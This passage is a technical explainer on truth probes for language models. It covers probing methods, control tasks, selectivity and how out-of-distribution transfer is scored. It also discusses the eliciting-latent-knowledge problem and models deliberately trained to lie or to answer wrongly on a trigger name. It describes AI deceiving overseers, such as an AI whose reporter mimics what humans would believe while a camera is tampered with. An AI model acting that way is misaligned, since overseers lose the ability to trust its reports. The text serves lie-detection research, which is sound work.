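# Out-of-distribution generalization as a test for truth and knowledge probes

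## What a truth probe is and why researchers want it to generalize

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, recorded while the model processes a statement, to score whether the statement is true. Some researchers build truth probes to find out what a model has learned about the world. Others, mostly in AI safety, want to use them as lie detectors that flag outputs contradicting what the model represents internally as true. Both uses require a probe to work on data that differ systematically from its training data, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution generalization, or transfer. Since about 2022, safety researchers have increasingly judged truth probes by how well they generalize in this way.

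### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model then updates these vectors in a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, and in a large model it has thousands of entries.

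Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so researchers usually read the activation at or near the end of a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example "The earth is round". If the model computes whether this sentence is true, the activation at "round" can encode the result, but the activation at "The" cannot, because it doesn't depend on any of the words that follow.

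The probe gets this vector and never the text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare the task to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. Most truth probes are linear. They multiply each entry of the activation h by a weight, add up the results and add a constant:

score = w · h + b

The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it. The constant b sets the boundary between "false" and "true". The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score s into a probability between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. A probe this simple can do little computation of its own, so its success suggests that the information was easy to extract. However, even a small probe may learn the task itself, and this concern motivates the measure called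 selectivity.

### Three ways of finding w

Logistic regression sets p = σ(w · h + b) and adjusts w and b to make p high for statements labelled true and low for statements labelled false. The penalty for each example is −log p if the label is true and −log(1 − p) if it is false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) calls logistic regression at a single layer and token the most studied form of activation probe.

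Difference in means is a cruder method. It averages the activations of the true statements (μ₁) and of the false statements (μ₀), and points w from the false average to the true one: w ∝ μ₁ − μ₀. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced it to this field as mass-mean probing. Suppose activations had only two entries, and that true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). Then w is (2, 0), so the second entry doesn't affect the score. Setting b = −4 puts the boundary halfway between the averages, so a new activation of (2.5, 7) scores 5 − 4 = 1 and is classified as true. Logistic regression might well give the second entry some weight, because it uses whatever separates the training examples, and an entry with the same average in both groups can still help separate them if it tracks noise in the first entry.

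The third method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), finds its direction without truth labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, based it on the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They begin with contrast pairs, each made of two inputs that differ only in whether the answer given is true or false. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the pair is the question answered "Yes" and the question answered "No".

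The two activations in a pair differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, since one input ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To take this out, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each member of the pair a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

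consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input meets this condition, but its confidence term is 0.25 per pair. The confidence term would not be enough alone, because it is zero for a probe that always outputs 0. For a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, for a total of 0.05.

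Levinstein and Herrmann point out that, as a side effect, CCS training drives the outputs to the extremes however unsure the underlying model may be. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give almost none. One can therefore read a CCS output as a yes or a no, but not as the model's degree of confidence.

CCS also has a sign ambiguity. Reversing the signs of w and b turns every p into 1 − p but leaves a consistent probe's loss unchanged, so the method finds an axis without determining which end is "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings on each test set and kept the better one, so their accuracies cannot fall below 50%. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, instead flip a probe that does worse than chance on labelled validation examples from the source, the dataset on which they trained the probe.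 Both approaches use some labels to choose the sign, although CCS itself trains without them.

On ten question-answering datasets, averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label, reached 67.2%. Logistic regression trained with labels, which Burns and colleagues treated as a ceiling, reached 83.7%. The CCS result was impressive for a method without labels, but the method's logical premise is weak because, as Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, arbitrary features satisfy the same consistency structure. For example, the probabilities that a statement is "true and widely believed" and that it is "false or not widely believed" also add up to one.

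### Scoring a probe on familiar data

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. Many papers instead use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the probe scores a random true example above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives four true statements the scores 3.1, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4, and four false ones 1.5, 0.1, −0.8 and −2.0. Of the sixteen possible pairs of a true and a false statement, the true statement scores higher in all except two (1.2 and 0.4 against 1.5), so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and ranking every pair backwards gives 0.

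With the threshold at zero, accuracy here is 75% because two false statements have positive scores. Adding 5 to every score makes the probe classify every statement as true, which lowers its accuracy to 50% but leaves the AUROC unchanged. AUROC measures only how the scores are ordered, so it depends on w but not on b.

Researchers also use such scores to choose a layer. Mallen and colleagues choose the earliest layer whose AUROC is above 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scores 0.90, the chosen layer must score at least 0.88.

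In a standard in-distribution test, the probe is tested on held-out examples from the same dataset as its training data. Burns and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 examples from each dataset and randomly assigned 60% to training and 40% to testing. This guards against a probe that has only memorised its training examples, but the two parts are still alike in topic, wording and source of labels. If the true statements in a dataset happen to contain familiar names and the false ones don't, a probe that detects familiar names rather than truth will pass.

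### What the label "true" may stand for

A label in a dataset is a mark that somebody put there, and a probe learns to predict the mark. What the mark amounts to inside the model is a further question, with at least four candidate answers. These invented cases show how they come apart:

| Statement and setting | The fact | What the model believes | What the model will say | What most people would say |
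|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", asked plainly | true | true | true | true |
| The same statement, after an instruction to lie | true | true | false | true |
| A popular misconception that the model repeats though its training text refutes it | false | false | true | true |
| A mistake that the model took from bad sources | false | true | true | false |

Simple factual datasets consist almost entirely of cases like the plain question about Paris, where every column agrees. Mallen and colleagues had this problem with their "quirky" models, which they had trained to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. They trained their probes on prompts that the model answers correctly, so the labels fit "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" equally well. In a companion essay on how the CCS paper "Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme", Burns worried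 about confusing what a human would say is true with what the model itself takes to be true. He guessed that the models of the time represented roughly the former, and that only later, superhuman models would also represent the latter.

A probe can also be accurate about the facts without measuring what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose only source is an uncle who is always wrong about stocks. The forecaster does very well by predicting the opposite of whatever the uncle predicts, but these forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs. Likewise, a probe can use information in a model's activations to produce correct answers that play no part in what the model does.

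This is why Herrmann and Levinstein say a belief-like representation should be more than accurate. It should also be coherent (for example, marking "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" as both true or both false), guide the model's output, and be uniform. A uniform representation can be read in the same way across domains, so a probe that works for the sizes of numbers also works for the locations of cities. Transfer is therefore part of what it would take for a model to have beliefs that a probe can read, as well as a check on the probe's quality.

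Researchers still dispute whether language models have beliefs, and experimenters use different working definitions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) counts a statement as a model's belief if the model affirms it consistently across related questions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant says in five sampled answers when it has no incentive to lie. That study also discards every question the assistant gets wrong, so the beliefs in its data always match the facts, and the model's statements depart from both only when it is role-playing.

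Hollinsworth and colleagues want to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false. Such a statement may in fact be true, since a model that is wrong about a river's course could describe the course correctly while trying to lie. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: clear evidence in the conversation itself, the answer the model gives once the experimenter removes a pressure to say otherwise, or training on text that the model could not have predicted well without absorbing the claim.

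Experimenters often have less evidence of what a model believes than they assume. *Did you lie?* (2026) examined models that researchers had trained to lie, and found that many of them did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. This makes earlier results on such models, good or bad, hard to interpret. Even a perfect reading of a model's beliefs would not catch all deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that the lie-detector approach equates deception with lying, when a model can mislead people without saying anything false.

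### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The safety case for truth probes goes back to a problem posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021. The report imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to human judges. The video might look good because the diamond is safe or because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly when there is tampering, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, and ARC asks how to get that information out.

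The obvious plan is to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter trains only on cases simple enough for people to follow, because those are the only ones they can label correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that might result. The "direct translator" answers using the information in the predictor's computation. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from watching the video. People are right about the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when a person would be fooled, which is when the answer matters. If the human labellers make occasional mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistakes.

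A truth probe is about the simplest reporter one could build, and it has the same problem. The translator and the simulator agree on every case in the easy region, so adding more test cases from that region cannot distinguish them. One would expect an in-distribution accuracy of 99% from either.

Burns's essay gives reasons to hope that a probe might find the right feature anyway. True sentences tend to follow true sentences, so truth is useful for predicting text, and a capable model may well represent it. Neural networks often represent useful features as directions. If truth is one such direction, a probe that finds it using easy statements could also work on hard ones.

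Levinstein and Herrmann are less hopeful because researchers can train and test a probe only on statements that the model is in a position to know and that people can label beyond dispute. That rules out "France is hexagonal" and claims about how a higher minimum wage affects employment. Among the statements that remain, the true ones also tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify online, so a probe for any of these properties would score well. Researchers can add examples that separate some of these properties, but not all of them, because nobody can confidently label the statements they would need. This seems right, and it means that a better dataset can narrow the range of things a probe may have learned but can't reduce it to one.

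Paul Christiano had already proposed training a system to answer honestly where people can check, then testing whether it stays honest where they cannot. To simulate this, experimenters withhold answers they have. In his example, a model has learned to predict both English and French. Experimenters would train it to answer English questions about the grammar of French sentences and the meanings of French words, but never about tone. Bilingual speakers would then grade its answers about tone. Since the model already uses tone to predict the next word, a failure would show that it does not report knowledge it has.

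The proposal concerned a model's trained answers rather than probes, but transfer tests of truth probes have the same design. The source dataset stands in for what people can check, and a different target dataset stands in for what they cannot. Christiano wanted only three to five categories of question instead of a thousand, because the real problem involves a few large jumps to new kinds of question. He expected training on two categories to fail on the third, but thought it more likely to work if the model was also trained to give at least plausible answers there. He cautioned that even good results might not carry over to tasks that no human understands, because honest answers about French are close to text the model saw in its original training. As a cleaner test, he suggested a system that plays the computer game StarCraft and has to explain its play without ever having read about the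 game.

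## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's 98% accuracy on held-out statements does not show how much of the computation needed to predict the labels was done by the language model and how much by the probe. Even if the activation at the end of "Paris is in France" recorded only which words the sentence contains, a large enough probe, given enough labelled sentences, could learn that "Paris" goes with "France" and "Tokyo" with "Japan". It would then classify statements about capitals well, even though the model had never represented any of them as true.

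Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They studied grammar rather than truth because most probing research at the time focused on whether activations encode properties such as parts of speech. They gave the same probe a second task with randomly drawn answers, which the language model could not have learned. The probe's score on this control task indicates how much the probe can learn by itself.

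### How a control task works

In part-of-speech tagging, a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. A word type is a distinct word, however often it occurs, so "the dog saw the cat" has five word occurrences but four types. For their control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly drew one tag for each word type and gave it to every occurrence of that type. If they drew the adverb tag for "dog", then "dog" is labeled an adverb in every sentence. They drew tags at the frequencies found in the real task, so the two tasks have a similar mix of labels.

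A control task needs two properties, which Hewitt and Liang call structure and randomness. Structure means that the label depends only on the word type. If every occurrence had its own random label, nothing a probe learned in training would help it on new sentences. Randomness means that each type's label is drawn independently. If the labels followed a pattern, such as one label for all animals, the probe might read a category that the model already encodes. With both properties, a probe can succeed on held-out text only by identifying the word from its activation and mapping it to the label learned in training. The best possible accuracy is therefore the share of test occurrences whose word type also appeared in training, plus the share gained by guessing on the rest.

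Their other task was to find each word's grammatical parent (in "the dog barked", the parent of "the" is "dog"). The answer here is a position in the sentence, so Hewitt and Liang drew one of three rules for each word type: always attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. For both tasks they define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, and trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences with hand-annotated grammar. They compared simple probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that in this case had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The simple probe was linear for tagging and bilinear for grammatical parents. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by combining their activations through one weight matrix.

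| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Grammatical parent | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Grammatical parent | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

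The three tagging probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLPs are far better at learning random ones, so their 0.1-point advantage on real tags may come from memorisation. For grammatical parents, the MLPs gain three to five points over the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang accept that some of this gain may reflect information that a bilinear probe cannot extract. They also found that researchers can often make an MLP more selective with little loss of accuracy. Cutting an MLP's single hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity on tagging from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, randomly switches off some of its inputs during training, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

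Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear tagging probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word from it. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from probes that map individual words to their usual tags.

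### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. If both had the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits to send, so a label with p = 0.9 would take 0.15 bits and one with p = 0.5 would take 1 bit. But Bob does not have the probe, so the message needs additional bits to make up for that.

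Voita and Titov do this in two ways. In the variational code, Alice also sends the probe's weights, which are cheaper to send when they need little precision. In the online code, she sends a first block of t₁ labels without any probe. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With K possible labels, the total is

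online length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block, from the probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Suppose there are 1,000 true/false labels, and the first block of 100 takes 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on that block gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in each remaining case, the other 900 labels take 137 bits. The total is 237 bits instead of 1,000. A probe that needed 800 examples to learn the same rule would save far fewer bits.

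Voita and Titov reran the tagging experiment with a two-hidden-layer MLP. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. They also tested the layer below, which holds a vector for each word before the model takes context into account. There the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267. When they repeated this comparison with ten probe designs, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length is a better guide than selectivity to whether a rule is easy to find in the activations, because it depends much less on the choice of probe.

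### Whether the question makes sense

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" as a false dichotomy. In their view, a probe estimates the mutual information between the activation R and the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers can't compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected −log p is never below it, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information. The probe with the most accurate probabilities gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should use the strongest probe they can train rather than a deliberately weak one.

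The same paper contains the best reason not to stop at measuring information. If every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the activations hold exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. For truth probes, the words of a sentence such as "Paris is in France" already determine the label, because they identify the fact at issue. By this measure, even a network with random weights would hold all the information about truth, as long as it produced different activations for different sentences. The measure therefore cannot show that a model has worked out what is true. Pimentel and colleagues concede that many researchers care about how easily a probe can extract the information, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Voita and Titov's code length is one candidate.

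Pimentel and colleagues also propose a different kind of control. A "control function" c keeps the real labels and removes information from the input, for example by replacing each activation with a fixed vector for the word. The gain is what the full activation adds:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They tested BERT, another language model from 2018, in eleven languages. Its activations predicted parts of speech better than fixed word vectors in only five languages, and the gain was less than 9% of the total uncertainty. The activations predicted the type of grammatical relation between two words better in all eleven, with a gain of at most 12%. Knowing the word is enough to predict most tags, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that a probe can do well by recognising words.

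Pimentel and colleagues have two objections to control tasks themselves. First, assigning random labels by word type makes the task unnatural. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table. Second, they ask why researchers should penalise memorisation, given that people learn words partly by memorising them. This second objection has less force for truth probes, because safety researchers want to use them on statements that nobody can label, and a probe that has only memorised which statements are true is no use there.

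### Whose ability the control task measures

One could attribute a high control score to the probe, since the language model has no information about the random tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes, logistic regression and an MLP, with a method that has no separate classifier. This method trains a series of vectors that are placed before the text and lead GPT-2 itself to output the tag.

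This prompting method looked the least selective of the three. It learned 74.5% of the random tags, compared with 69.6% for the MLP and 48.8% for logistic regression, and its selectivity was 19.8, compared with 24.4 and 40.8. Li and colleagues then replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones and repeated the test. The prompting method's control accuracy fell to 7.7%, barely above the 6.6% it would get by always choosing the most common tag. Logistic regression fell to 35.8% and the MLP to 45.7%. Since the probing methods had not changed, control accuracy must also depend on the model's activations. The model has not learned the random tags, but its activations can make each word easy or hard for a probe to identify.

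Hewitt and Liang's own results support the same conclusion, because the control accuracy of their linear probe fell from 71.2% to 65.2% between ELMo's two layers. They described a probe's success as depending on both the probe and its material. The GPT-2 result therefore rules out using the control score as a measure of the probe's capacity alone, but it does not refute selectivity.

### How many random labels a linear probe can fit

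Most truth probes are linear, and linear probes were the most selective in Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment. But a linear probe can still memorise a small dataset completely if the activations have enough dimensions, so using a linear probe doesn't guarantee selectivity.

Take N activations h₁, …, h_N with d entries each, and give each one a label y of +1 or −1 in any way at all. A linear probe fits the labels exactly if

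w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i

This is a set of N equations with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant b. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning they have no special alignment (in a plane, no three lie on one line). If N is at most d + 1, the equations are then independent and have a solution whatever the labels are. In a plane, for instance, a straight line can separate three such points under all eight possible labelings. With four points, this isn't always possible. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

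Thomas Cover worked out the general count in 1965. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) states his theorem for boundaries through the origin in M dimensions, where the number of labellings that a linear classifier can produce is

C(N, M) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose M−1) ]

The constant b acts as one extra dimension, so M = d + 1. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points form a square, the two missing labellings are those that pair opposite corners. When N is no larger than M, the formula gives all 2^N possible labellings.

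Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters have activations with 4,096 entries. A linear probe on such activations can fit any labels for up to 4,097 points in general position, so it can easily fit random labels for 1,000 statements. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains that a linear classifier can still produce half of all labellings when there are twice as many points as dimensions, which here means 8,194 statements, counting the bias as a dimension. By Cover's formula, the share drops sharply around that number, from more than 99.9% of labellings for 7,900 points to less than 0.1% for 8,500. With 1,000 statements, the truth probe has about four weights for every label, so it has much more room to memorise than Hewitt and Liang's linear tagger, which had about 46,000 weights for some 950,000 training labels, or one weight for every 20 labels.

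Real activations may not be in general position, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that a linear classifier can then produce fewer labellings. Researchers also usually penalise large weights, which makes it harder to fit random labels exactly. Still, perfect accuracy on 1,000 training statements is no evidence that a model represents truth, because only results on held-out statements can provide such evidence.

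### A control task for true and false statements

Hewitt and Liang's ceiling on control accuracy can be used to predict control results for truth probes, which they did not discuss. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 different statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. A researcher trains a probe on 700 and tests it on the other 300, the same proportions as in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), and the probe classifies 98% of the test statements correctly.

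For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 statements and trains the same kind of probe on 700 of the results. By Cover's theorem, the probe can fit all 700 labels. The other 300 tosses are independent of those 700 and of the activations, so each prediction on them has a 50% chance of being right, whatever the probe has learned. The expected score is 150 out of 300, and the actual score will lie between 133 and 167 about 19 times in 20. Selectivity is therefore around 98 − 50 = 48 percentage points.

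The expected score on this control task is also 50% for every other probe, including a huge neural network and a lookup table that had memorised the training set. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 50, so it ranks probes exactly as accuracy does. A probe that reached 98% by detecting familiar place names would also have a selectivity of 48.

Something similar happened in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which uses probes to predict statistics of short word sequences, with no sequence in both the training and the test data. The control labels depend on the sequence, so the control probe cannot predict them for new ones. It does worse than always guessing the average, so selectivity is higher than the real probe's own score. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way label scored between 69% and 91% on thirteen models.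 With shuffled labels, they scored between 32.6% and 34.1%, close to the one in three expected from guessing. A control like this can reveal a mistake, such as test examples that have leaked into the training data. But it is weak evidence about what the probe learned, because a probe of any size should get about the same control score if no input recurs.

A control task needs structure, meaning that its random labels must belong to something that recurs. Short descriptions of the method tend to omit this requirement. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs and recommends that researchers report it, but does not mention recurrence.

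In the city dataset, the city could play that role. Suppose there are 250 cities with four statements each. For Paris, the probe trains on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and is tested on "Paris is in Europe" and "Paris is in Africa". The researcher tosses one coin per city, so all four statements about Paris get the same random label. A probe that can recognise the city from the activation can apply the label it learned in training to the test statements, so its control accuracy can range from about 50% to 100%. If two probes both score 98% on truth, but one scores 95% on the control task and the other 60%, their selectivities are 3 and 38 percentage points.

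How to interpret this difference depends on whether memorisation helps with the real task. Memorising words helps with part-of-speech tagging because most words nearly always have the same tag, but memorising cities doesn't help with truth here because half the statements about each city are true. The control score would show that a probe could memorise cities, but not that it gained anything by doing so. The control is more useful when the recurring item also predicts the real label. Suppose "Paris is in France" is in the training data and "France contains Paris" is in the test data. A probe could memorise the pair Paris–France as "true" and so label the second statement correctly. Assigning random labels to such pairs would measure how easily it can do this. The researcher could also keep all versions of a fact on the same side of the split, which removes the opportunity to memorise and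 returns control accuracy to 50%.

### Control tasks in recent work

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give a good example of how to choose a recurring item. They take the activation at one token of a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and insert it into a run in which the model must answer immediately. They label the activation positive if the model then answers correctly, and train a linear probe to predict this label.

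Different chains share token positions, such as the tenth token, and activations from earlier positions succeed more often. A probe could therefore score well by estimating the position and predicting its usual success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test this. The "origin" control gives all activations at the same position one random label, so it tests whether a probe can recognise positions. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. Each position keeps its true success rate, and a probe can do well only by learning those rates.

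They measured selectivity in AUROC instead of accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probes reached 0.836, the origin control 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552. The probes can recognise positions to some extent, but the success rates of those positions account for only a small part of the real score. The within-position control avoids the difficulty in the city example because it measures how much the shortcut contributes to the score on the real task, not just whether a probe could learn an arbitrary version of it. It also helps identify probes that detect little. On a task about judging causes, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.524, only 0.042 above the within-position control.

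Other researchers compare the activations with the text itself. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels and also trains a classifier on sequences of three to five characters from the input, without any activations. This text-only classifier resembles Pimentel and colleagues' control functions, since it keeps the real labels but receives less information as input. For a truth probe, it would show whether wording or familiar names are enough to predict the labels, which assigning random labels to individual statements cannot show. It would still miss a shortcut that depends on the model's own knowledge, such as how common a claim was in its training text.

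## How a transfer test is scored

Unlike a control task, which changes the labels on the same data, a transfer test uses new data with real labels. The researcher picks a source, a target, a layer and a probing method, trains the probe on the source, and fixes w and b. The fixed probe then scores the target examples. The researcher compares the result with a floor, the score of a method the probe should beat, and a ceiling, roughly the best score one could hope for on that target. Each of these choices can change the conclusion.

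In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark train each probe on a random 80% of its source dataset. They test it on the remaining 20% if the source and target are the same dataset, and on the whole target otherwise. They use logistic regression trained on the target itself as the ceiling.

The source and target data must not share facts either. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles. They trained probes on the textbook-style versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in every style. AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 outside the textbook style. When they tested on all 500 questions in the new styles, including rewrites of the training questions, it fell by only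 0.053, so the overlap hid nearly half of the drop.

### Reading a table of sources and targets

With several datasets, researchers train a probe on each one and test it on all of them. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each source and a column for each target. These are the AUROCs that Mishra and colleagues found for their four styles, averaged over four language models:

| Source ↓ / Target → | Textbook | Patient | Clinical note | Colloquial |
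|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.631 | 0.696 |
| Patient | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.640 | 0.702 |
| Clinical note | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.684 | 0.662 |
| Colloquial | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.730 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the in-distribution scores. Along the top row, the textbook probe falls from 0.780 on its own style to 0.631 on clinical notes, a drop of 0.149. But even a probe trained on clinical notes scores only 0.684 on them, so 0.096 of the drop reflects the difficulty of clinical notes, and only 0.053 comes from training on a different style. Comparing scores down a column is therefore the better way to measure transfer. The matrix need not be symmetric. The clinical-note probe scores 0.731 on textbook questions, which is higher than its score on its own style and higher than the textbook probe's score on clinical notes.

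Ranking probes by their row averages favours those trained on datasets where every other probe scores poorly, because each average includes the probe's high score on its own dataset. To avoid this, *How well do truth probes generalise?* compares its 1,440 probes in pairs, with the probes made from eight methods, ten layers and 18 datasets. Each comparison uses only datasets on which neither probe was trained, and the probe with the most wins ranks first.

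### Three normalized scores

An AUROC of 0.79 is poor if a probe could have reached 0.99 on the same target, and excellent if the limit is 0.80. Researchers have rescaled transfer scores in three main ways to account for this.

Mallen and colleagues use the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Their quirky models answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and make systematic errors when it names Bob. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, so it represents a probe that merely picks up the answer the model is about to give. Averaged over the datasets, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, trained on Alice's easy questions, reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones:

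PGR = (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76

Mallen and colleagues give 75%, and the small difference comes from rounding.

This ratio becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. On a dataset about who wrote which books, both rounded to 0.64, and contrast-consistent search got a PGR of −14.59 while difference in means got 5.38. If the unrounded floor were 0.638 and the ceiling 0.642, an AUROC of 0.58 would give a PGR of −14.5, and one of 0.66 would give 5.5. On a dataset about regional capitals, where the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, logistic regression got a PGR of −0.93, which corresponds to a respectable AUROC of about 0.85.

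For this reason, Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs first and then take the ratio. Averaging the best method's eleven separate PGRs instead gives 0.27, compared with the reported 0.75. For contrast-consistent search, it gives −1.46, compared with 0.54.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* uses recovered accuracy, which has no floor:

recovered accuracy = accuracy of the transferred probe / accuracy of the best probe trained on the target

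To set the ceiling, the study trains probes on the target dataset with every method and layer, picks the best on validation data and measures its accuracy on separate test data. A probe's score is its own accuracy divided by that ceiling, capped at 100%. When a commenter asked whether a random probe would get 100%, the author replied that it would do poorly, because it is compared with the best probe for that dataset. That is true where the best probe is very accurate, but if the best probe reaches only 60% on a two-answer dataset, tossing a coin scores 50/60, or 83%. This is above the 80% threshold used in the study's headline result.

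Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They define

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the accuracy on the target after training on the source, and T is the accuracy after training on the target. Z is the zero-shot accuracy, measured without either kind of training by taking the response that the model predicts better as text. Elicitation is the same ratio as recovered accuracy, without the cap. Differential elicitation subtracts the zero-shot accuracy, so even perfect transfer scores only (T − Z)/T. This maximum was about 48% on the GENIES benchmark, where the best method scored 12%.

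The following invented cases show how far the scores can disagree. The floor takes the place of Z.

| Case | Score | Floor | Ceiling | PGR | Recovered accuracy or elicitation | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transfer | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
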